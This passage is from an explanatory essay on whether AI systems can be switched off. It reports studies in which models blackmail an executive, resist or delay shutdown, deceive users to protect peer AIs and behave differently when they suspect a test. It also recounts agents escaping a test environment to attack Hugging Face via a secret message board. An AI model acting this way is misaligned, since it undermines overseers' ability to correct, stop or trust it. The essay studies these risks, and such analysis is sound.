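Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, reported much worse behaviour in a more dramatic setting. A model handling email for a fictional company learns that an executive is having an affair and will replace it later that day. Anthropic ran 16 models 100 times each and counted how often they tried to blackmail the executive. In one version, the model had an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, which the company was about to abandon. In another, it had no assigned goal and read in the emails that its replacement would have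 the same priorities.

To see whether a goal could cause harm without any threat, Anthropic wrote a separate scenario in which the model was safe from replacement but could leak secret documents to a company that shared its goal. These are some of the results:

| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
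| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement. GPT-4.1 seems to have acted only to protect its assigned goal, since the threat of replacement alone had no effect on it. Claude Opus 4 is harder to explain that way, because it blackmailed the executive in 86 per cent of runs where it had no goal to protect. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others doubted that the new system had the same priorities. Anthropic suspects that the behaviour came from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

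A direct order not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. Clear instructions were therefore not enough here, though this order banned a particular act and didn't tell the model to accept being replaced. In another test, which Anthropic calls extremely contrived, the model could leave the executive to die in an emergency. Seven of the ten models Anthropic reported on did so in more than half of the runs.

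These rates are a poor guide to how often an AI office assistant would blackmail somebody, because Anthropic wrote the emails to make honest alternatives look hopeless and revised the prompts until two of its own models often misbehaved. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Still, the results show that safety training in 2025 had not given most of these models a firm rule against blackmail.

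### Rates in 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest and broadest figures. Elliott Thornley, the philosopher behind the shutdown theorems, is a co-author. The researchers took recorded sessions of AI agents doing software work, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what a model did next. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests. The sessions came from two sets of benchmark tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents.

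An agent that reads a stop request also has to consider whether an attacker wrote it. Biyani and colleagues first ran the benchmark tasks without giving the models a way to check this, with 300 tests per model on each benchmark. They then ran the same tasks with a way for the models to check that a request came from the authorised operator. They also hid 32 fake stop requests per model in files and data that the agent was reading. The correct response to these was to carry on.

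| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no check available | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
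| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The percentages are the share of genuine requests that the model did not obey. They are far below Palisade's, but we can't read them as a decline, because Palisade counted models that got around a shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues gave their agents no mechanism to tamper with, and counted models that kept working, put off stopping or refused.

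Some of this disobedience is also less sinister than it looks. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of the requests it could not check, but it also ignored all but one of the fakes, so it may ignore some orders because they are unsigned. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all genuine requests and most of the fake ones, so an attacker could stop it by planting a sentence in a spreadsheet. In about 18 per cent of the disobedient responses in the SWE-chat sessions, the model agreed to stop but used the wrong command.

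About 61 per cent of the disobedient responses in SWE-chat, however, came after the model had checked the request and received confirmation that it was genuine. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown and still put it off because its finished work was "unsubmitted". When it was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and ordered to stop, it took the warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi also did poorly in production emergencies, when an operator is especially likely to need a working off switch. It disobeyed 7.4 per cent of those requests in SWE-chat.

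*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up to its blackmail results, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test. However, in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the test-like scenarios. A near-zero score on a well-known test may therefore show only that the developer has fixed the specific behaviour being tested.

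### Three explanations

There are three main explanations of why models resist being shut down. They may be trying to finish the assigned task, imitating stories about AI, or acting on a stable preference for continuing to exist. Each explanation predicts that different changes to a test should end the resistance.

| Explanation | What should end the resistance |
|---|---|
| Finishing the task | Letting the model finish first, or ranking shutdown above the task |
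| Imitating stories | A dull setting, or training on different stories |
| A stable preference for existing | Neither of these, as long as the model believes the threat is real |

The models' efforts to finish their task explain Palisade's results well. Models stopped interfering when DeepMind's researchers told them that shutdown took priority, and also when the researchers let them finish. Biyani and colleagues found that many models gave the task as their reason for disobeying, although over half of the disobedient responses on SWE-bench gave no reason, and a model's stated reason may not be the real cause. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind also found that sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. Businesses almost never write prompts that stress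 a goal's importance.

Claude Opus 4 also turned to blackmail without an assigned goal, which the task can't explain. Kutasov and colleagues think the cause is largely imitation. On their account, Claude's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when the model had to act as an agent in a tense office drama, it imitated what it had learned from internet text and fiction about how an AI behaves in such a scene. To test this, they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, and it behaved much worse when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. They also trained a model on newly written stories about AIs that behave well, none specifically about blackmail, and its misconduct fell significantly. A larger training set that added documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

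This is good evidence that what a model reads about AI affects what it does, but it doesn't show that imitation is the only cause. Stories about well-behaved machines also contain moral lessons, and a model might improve because it learned those. Kutasov and colleagues got an even larger improvement from training in which no AI was in danger. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it advised people facing ethical dilemmas, and its average rate of misconduct across three tests fell from 22 per cent to about zero.

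The evidence for a stable preference is the most disputed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a preference by asking 23 models to judge 1,000 proposed software upgrades. Each model judged every case twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed replacement. The replacement always had better average scores. Most models contradicted themselves in more than 40 per cent of cases, arguing to keep the old system when they played the old system and to install the new one when they played the new one. The rate was 61 per cent for GPT-5.2, 20 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

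A model could produce the same result by arguing for whichever side it is assigned, as a lawyer does, without caring who wins. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this with a neutral role, and find that the models' judgement was mainly distorted when they played the system in use. But the replacement really was better, so a model arguing for it would agree with a neutral judge anyway. The rate also changes too easily to reflect a fixed preference. For one version of Qwen3-30B, it fell from 33 per cent to 3 per cent when the prompt told the model to accept replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a low score but, oddly, in a test with real benchmark results it often agreed to be replaced by weaker models.

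In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) told eight models about past dealings with another AI, and all eight took steps to protect it, including deceiving users and interfering with its shutdown. Fortune reports that Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7 per cent of trials when the earlier dealings had been friendly. Neither an assigned task nor a wish for their own survival easily explains the models' behaviour. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that none of the prompts stressed the importance of completing a goal. The models may have been imitating fiction, where loyal machines are common, or they may have learned a habit of protecting whatever has been helpful.

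The clearest evidence against a strong and stable preference for survival comes from comparing two of the 2025 studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted being wiped and replaced in all 1,000 of DeepMind's runs, yet it resorted to blackmail in 78 per cent of Anthropic's runs when the scenario gave it no motive except avoiding replacement. A model with such a preference should have resisted in both. However, the studies differ in more than one way, since DeepMind gave a clear order to accept shutdown and used a plain maths exercise, while Anthropic gave no such order and used a thriller-like scenario.

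To separate the explanations, researchers would have to vary these features one at a time in the same model. They could compare a finished task with an unfinished one, and a dull setting with a dramatic one, before and after training the model on different stories. If the model still gave something up to avoid shutdown with no task left, in a dull setting and after the new training, that would be strong evidence of a stable preference. None of these studies makes all these comparisons. DeepMind's version with the finished task comes closest. The model didn't resist shutdown in that version, but DeepMind didn't vary the setting or the model's training.

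### From tests to real use

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether its situation was real. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the cases it called real and 6.5 per cent of those it called a test, which suggests that ordinary tests may understate the problem. In DeepMind's maths exercise, though, suspicion accompanied resistance. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply with an instruction to allow shutdown, it considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Since recognising a test may raise or lower the rate of resistance, nobody can correct for it by adding a few percentage points to the result.

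Biyani and colleagues reduced this problem by using real developers' sessions. They used two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79 on average, about the same as the 0.81 for a separate set of transcripts from real use. Four of the seven models obeyed every request in these sessions. This is probably the best evidence that leading models usually stop when an authorised person tells them to, at least in software work.

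Even a low rate of disobedience can leave many agents running. About 30,000 agents are at work on Anthropic's main platform at any one time. If an operator told that many agents to stop and one in 1,000 disobeyed, 30 would carry on. This hardly matters for ordinary programming, because the operator can end the process from outside. It matters more if one of those agents is doing something harmful. Agents can do harm while pursuing an assigned task, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed.

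Good behaviour in these tests is weak evidence that a superintelligent system would be safe, because even a model that strongly preferred to stay on might comply while people can easily stop it. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent would get a perfect score on their test if it persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown. They tested only goals given in the prompt, but a misaligned system might have acquired its goals in training.

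The bad results are a poor guide to more capable systems too. Many of the failures came from unclear instructions, and a more capable system may be better at working out what people meant. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, giving one model more time to reason cut its rate of contradictory answers from 70 to 38 per cent, although the model may also have become better at recognising the test. Developers have shown that they can train away some of the behaviour.

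Passing a shutdown test is less reassuring if the system can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a future system has a lasting preference for staying on, and that a system without this preference always passes. A pass lowers that chance to about 1 per cent if a system with the preference would fail nine times in ten, but only to about 9 per cent if it would recognise the test and pass nine times in ten.

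## Whether people could switch off an advanced system in practice

An operator can stop a machine without its cooperation. A language model runs on chips in a data centre, so cutting the electricity stops it even if it ignores every request to stop. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, who calls a local cutoff switch "probably technically trivial" and says, "You literally unplug a cable." Cutting the network connection may also be enough, because an agent that can't reach other computers can't attack them.

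This argument covers a lot of cases. Developers usually own or rent the servers their models run on, and the most capable models need so many expensive chips that they can't easily move to a stranger's laptop. Vermeer believes that local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident that have happened so far. But he calls doing the same thing worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do", so people have to act while the problem is still local. They have to get through five steps:

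1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Find out where the system is running.
3. Have a means of stopping it there.
4. Have somebody with the authority to order the stop.
5. Accept what the stop will cost.

The switch works only if

time to notice + time to locate + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is beyond repair

Pulling out a cable makes the stop itself almost instant, but that doesn't help if noticing the problem took a month.

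### Noticing the problem

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when the agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the events of July 7 to 13. The groups focused on a secret message board the agents used to work together. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages there and about 700 had joined the attack.

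Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, sets out how OpenAI worked out what had happened.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11 to 13 | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents, and OpenAI gets in touch to ask about it |
| July 19 | OpenAI discovers an attack on Artifactory, a store of software packages, and starts revoking stolen credentials |
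| July 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that its own agents were the attackers |

OpenAI controlled its servers and could have cut the power at any moment. It had no reason to, because for nine days after the attack began it did not know that the agents were its own. Hugging Face knew about the attack but couldn't switch off somebody else's machines. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack itself, two days after detecting it. It had help from a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

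Another intrusion took longer to come to light. On June 18 agents got into a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, but this emerged only in August.

A defender of the off switch can fairly say that these were failures of monitoring, which companies can fix. OpenAI's technical report states that its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. The company plans to tighten network access in its research systems, improve its alerts and monitor the agents' written reasoning. These measures would probably catch a repeat of the attack. But OpenAI judged its guardrails on an attack it already knew about, and a new one would be harder to catch.

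Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) write in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detecting a loss of control depends on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its own developer, with little checking by outsiders. A model that behaves differently in tests can pass them, and if the developer's monitoring fails, an outside victim may be the first to find out.

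Automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands it, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out. For example, a data centre could cut off any agent that contacts a computer outside an approved list. A limit like this works within seconds, but only against dangers that its designers thought of. It can also fail, as OpenAI's test environment did when the agents it was supposed to contain got out.

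### Finding every copy

An agent can act on other people's computers while its model stays on the developer's servers. Cutting power to those servers stops the agent, but not programs it has already installed elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of.

The search gets much harder if the model has escaped. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. Nicolas Papernot, who works on computer security at the University of Toronto, describes a related case in NDTV's article. If somebody used AI to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, people would have to stop every copy at the same time, "device by device by device".

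If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 512 in the nine days that OpenAI needed to recognise its own agents. Defenders would have to remove every copy, because a single survivor could start the spread again. If they had a 99 per cent chance of removing each copy, independently of the others, their chance of removing all 512 would be 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of removing them all, they would need a chance of about 99.998 per cent for each copy.

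This calculation probably exaggerates the danger from today's largest models. An ordinary computer worm can run on almost any machine, but a leading AI model needs specialised chips, and their owners would probably notice if 512 sets of them were running somebody else's work. Somani and colleagues recommend tracking computing resources, which would make stray copies easier to find. This protection would weaken if developers learned to run equally capable models on cheaper hardware.

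Developers also publish the weights of some models. They can't then switch those models off, because other people have copies on machines that the developers don't control. Governments could still act against large data centres that run such a model, but they would have to find them first.

### What is left if the local switch fails

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looks at what the United States could do, alone and at short notice, about an AI system that threatened humanity and had spread around the world. The study leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. It assumes the system can keep running without human maintenance, and it considers three responses.

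The most drastic option for shutting down an advanced system is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small electronic components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection. Each pulse is also strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that the United States would need 50 to 100 explosions to cover its mainland, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

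Other nuclear powers could mistake these explosions for the start of a war and strike back. The pulses could also wreck electricity grids, which people need at least as much as the AI does. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, it might end up better off than the people who launched the attack.

Shutting down the internet would do less damage, though still a great deal. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

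- **Routing.** Networks use a system called the border gateway protocol to tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew their announcements together, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and many would have to act at the same moment.
- **Names.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this is probably the easier target. However, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly.
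- **Cables and exchanges.** More than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 submarine cables carry internet traffic. Disabling the 10 or 20 biggest exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most of the traffic, but private links and satellites would carry some of the rest.

None of these would remove the AI from the machines it was already on. People would have to find and remove it without the internet, while payments and industrial control systems were also failing.

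Vermeer's third response is to fight the AI with other AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. "Hunter/killer" programs would look for the rogue system and delete it. LeCun thought a specialised machine built to stop another would always win, but Vermeer is much less sure. A hunter that people keep under tight control may be too restricted to beat an opponent with no restrictions, and a hunter with more freedom could become a second problem. The hunter might have one large advantage, since its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue system would have to steal computing power.

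Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread worldwide, and that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis. His study is preliminary and doesn't estimate how likely such a spread is. But its findings are a serious problem for anyone who treats a global shutdown as the backup for a local one, because the technically easier measures may not stop the AI and the most destructive one may harm people more.

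### Chips that need permission to run

Engineers could build an off switch into the hardware. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a regular message from the authorities, perhaps once a minute.

The authorities would sign each message with a secret key. Every chip could check the signature, but nobody without the key could forge it. The message would also need to include the time, so that nobody could record it and play it back later.

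A signal that permits chips to run has an important advantage over one that tells them to stop. A rogue system could block a stop signal and keep running, but blocking a permission signal would switch it off. The authorities also wouldn't have to find every copy of the system, because they could shut down all the chips that depend on the permission signal by no longer sending it.

The security objection is that this gives whoever controls the signal enormous power. An attacker who blocked it could shut down hospitals and banks, and a thief with the secret key could keep a rogue system running after the authorities tried to stop it. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, argued in 2025 that built-in kill switches would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may not want chips that another government can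 turn off. But the objection is sound, since any central key is an attractive target. Dividing the key among several organisations would make it harder to steal, but the signal would be just as easy to block.

Designers would also have to choose how long a chip waits for a missing signal before it stops. If a signal were sent every minute and one in 10,000 failed to arrive, a chip that stopped after one missed signal would stop by accident about 53 times a year. A chip that waited a day would rarely stop by accident, but a rogue system would have a day to act. Existing chips don't need a permission signal, so for some years a system could run on those instead.

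### Who may order a shutdown

A developer can stop its own model without anyone's permission. Legal authority matters when the developer refuses, or when the people who see the danger work somewhere else. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work, because they have to decide in advance how they will respond.

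Governments have started to practise dealing with rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers. They had to work out what a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant and recommend a response.

The United States may also have forced a shutdown already. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. If this is accurate, the government could already stop some commercial models, but only with a law written for another purpose.

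On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives to give the government explicit powers. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely.

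The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There would first have to be a "covered incident", which means that outside structured testing a system has done at least one of the following:

- sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage through behaviour that its developer or operator did not intend
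- hidden a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The order would have to be proportionate, so it might require the company only to suspend some accounts. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights and records. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary took up to five days to decide. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

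Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would not give officials their own shutdown button or direct access to a company's servers. The company would still have to carry out an order to shut down its system. This is sensible because its engineers know how to stop the system safely, but the bill adds little if the engineers have lost control of it.

The maximum fine of $20 million a day would be much harder on small companies than on large ones. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day and couldn't pay the fine for long. A company that earns $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so the fine would be less than a fifth of its revenue. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which might worry a large company more than the fine.

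Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test was no longer "structured" once the agents had left the controlled environment, but the requirement that the company offers the system to others would be harder to get around. Homeland Security would have to update the bill's definitions within 90 days and could perhaps close this gap. Closing it would be worthwhile because a company usually has its most capable model for some time before customers can use it.

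The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. OpenAI recognised its own agents on July 20, so under this rule its report would have been due on August 4, about three weeks after the attack ended. A report at that point could help people learn from the attack, but it would come far too late to help stop it.

### Where the laws stand

On November 26 Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If that doesn't happen, he will have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate.

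Donald Trump could still veto the bill. Axios reported in September that he had rejected AI guardrails and had said the only one needed was a strong and smart president. Congress can override a veto with two thirds of the votes in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody votes. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it could need as many as 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

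California's governor issued an executive order in September 2026. Such an order can direct state agencies, but imposing new duties on private companies generally takes a law from the legislature, so the order is not a substitute for the federal bill.

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch that same month. The objection in the headline is that superintelligences created in the United States would still overpower a country that had its own switch. A British switch could stop a dangerous system running in Britain, though it couldn't shut down a data centre in Virginia. The objection is therefore an argument for the United States to have a switch, or for an agreement between countries.

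### What a shutdown costs

Suppose that a shutdown would cost an operator $50 million in lost business but would prevent $1 billion in damage if the emergency were real. If the operator had to pay for all the damage, it should shut the system down once the chance of a real emergency rose above 5 per cent. If it expected to pay for only $100 million, it would wait until the chance rose above 50 per cent. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial. This mismatch is the best argument for letting somebody outside the company order a shutdown.

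A government would also hesitate if many people depended on the system. If hospitals and payment systems stopped too, raising the total cost of the shutdown to $500 million, even an official who counted everybody's losses would wait until the chance of an emergency was above 50 per cent. Papernot expects the cost of using computing power as a kill switch to become "enormous" as businesses and public institutions build AI into their daily work.

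A system can therefore become hard to stop just by being useful, even if it never resists. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, told AFP that this growing dependence is a more concrete risk than a machine developing a will of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, but find it increasingly difficult to do so because it has no replacement.

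Organisations can prepare so that switching off an AI system causes less disruption. A hospital could train its staff to work without the AI and have them practise regularly. The AI Kill Switch Act tells officials to consider requiring companies to be able to move services to a backup or an earlier version of a model. An earlier version is a good backup unless it has the same fault as the new one. Independent backups cost more, and a company under pressure from its rivals will be tempted to go without them as long as nothing goes wrong.

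Developers have shown they will accept some of the disruption that stopping causes. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around a network filter, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

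But the companies mostly gave up training and testing time, which customers don't notice straight away. It would be harder to shut down a service that millions of people use, because of a suspicion that might be wrong.

### Persuading the person at the switch

The operator also has to stay willing to use the switch, even if the machine argues against it. This is why Hinton doubts that kill switches will work "in the long run", as he told CNN, according to Business Today.

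Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that current AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This supports Hinton's premise about persuasion. But people deciding whether to give to charity have little reason to be suspicious, whereas an operator in an emergency knows that the machine may be trying to manipulate her and can refuse to talk to it.

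The chance of a shutdown also depends on the rules about who can use the switch. Suppose that five people share responsibility for it and that the machine has an independent 80 per cent chance of persuading each of them not to use it. If any one of them can shut the system down, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If all five have to agree, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. The first figure is too optimistic, because an argument that persuades one of them will often persuade the others.

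Letting any one of several people shut the system down produces more false alarms. If each person would wrongly shut it down once in two years, five people would together do so about five times. That rate may be acceptable for a research system but intolerable for one that runs a power grid. A company could reduce the problem by letting any one person pause the system for an hour while the others review the evidence, provided the pause itself doesn't cause serious harm.

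Isolating the operators from the system doesn't fully solve the problem, because they still need information about what it is doing. If other AI systems summarise the logs and estimate the risk, they can influence the decision whether to switch it off, even if nobody talks to it directly. A superintelligence might also start influencing its operators long before an emergency, by working so reliably for years that they stop expecting to need the switch.

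## Arguments that superintelligence cannot be built

"Never" is the most powerful of the three replies, because it would make the other two unnecessary. It is also the hardest to defend, because it has to rule out every future machine. People who give this reply may mean any of three claims:

- No machine of any kind could outperform people at nearly all cognitive work.
- Such a machine is physically possible, but people will never find a method that produces one.
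- "Smarter than people" is a meaningless phrase, so there is nothing to build.

Each claim needs its own argument. Even if one method of building AI is bound to fail, another may work, and a limit on what computers can prove is irrelevant to whether intelligence can be measured on a scale.

### Whether physics allows it

In 2016 the AI100 panel wrote that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell objects that its report "provides no arguments or evidence whatever", and he compares the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He is less fair when he says the panel believes human-level AI is impossible. The panel wrote "probably", and it may have meant only film robots, since its sentence begins by mentioning the movies.

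Russell then asks, rhetorically, what could count as evidence that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. But physicists have found limits of this kind for other machines. Sadi Carnot worked out in 1824 that no heat engine running between two given temperatures can exceed a certain efficiency, whatever its design. Between 600 and 300 kelvin, for example, the limit is 50 per cent. If somebody derived a similar limit for thinking, and measurements showed that the brain comes close to it, that would be the evidence Russell asks for.

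Nobody has shown that superintelligence is physically impossible, and the brain doesn't appear to be near a physical limit. Its fastest signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels about two million times faster. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain runs on about 20 watts, but a machine could be larger and use more power. A research institute with 1,000 staff is also a physical system, and it already outperforms any one of its members. If thinking is a physical process, it would be very surprising if no physical system could do it better than a person.

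One could deny that thinking is a physical process. Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) considers the theological objection that God gives immortal souls to people but not to machines. Turing replied that this seems to limit God's power, since an almighty God could give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit, and so presumably to a machine.

Russell's argument makes a strong case that superintelligence is physically possible, but it doesn't show that people will find out how to build it. A design with 1,000 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰¹ versions, and if only a few of them worked, nobody would find one by trying versions at random. As the philosopher Jerry Fodor put it, flying pigs are also possible in principle, and "possible in principle bakes no bread". *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes him to introduce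 its own argument that people can't build superintelligence in practice.

Evolution produced human brains without a plan, which suggests that the search for a way to build intelligent machines isn't hopeless. But evolution took more than three billion years, and it may have failed on many other planets, where no one exists to observe the failure. Engineers, however, don't search at random, and they have working brains to study.

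### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that no computer could match a human mind comes from mathematical logic. The philosopher John Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed it in two books, starting in 1989. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. If such a system is consistent and can express basic arithmetic, there are statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. One of them, usually called G, amounts to "this system cannot prove G". The argument runs as follows:

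1. The mathematics that a computer can prove is the output of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, the computer can't prove the system's G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So no computer can do everything that a human mathematician can do.

Turing had already answered what he called "the mathematical objection" in 1950, using a similar result of his own. Suppose somebody asks a machine, M, whether another machine, D, will ever answer "Yes". D is designed to work out what M will say, then stay silent if M predicts a "Yes" and say "Yes" if M predicts silence. M must therefore either give a wrong answer or never answer. A person who knows how D works can see M's mistake, which Turing admitted "gives us a certain feeling of superiority".

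He didn't think this feeling was worth much. People often give wrong answers too, and nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. The person has also beaten only one machine. A second machine could spot M's mistake just as easily, so there may be a cleverer machine than any given one that a person can outwit.

Lucas's argument is weakest at step 3. To know that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. Without knowing this, she can prove only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove that as well. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960. She may be confident that a short list of axioms is consistent, but nobody could be confident of this for a program complicated enough to match a human mathematician.

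A person can have the same kind of limitation as the machine. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example of the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everybody except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas.

Penrose also proposed that brains use an undiscovered physical process that no computer could simulate. Few neuroscientists accept this. If he is right, ordinary computers may never match people, but engineers who understood the process could try to build a different kind of machine that uses it.

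Gödel's theorem implies that a superintelligence could not answer every mathematical question, but people can't either, and a superintelligence only has to do better than people.

### What machines will never do

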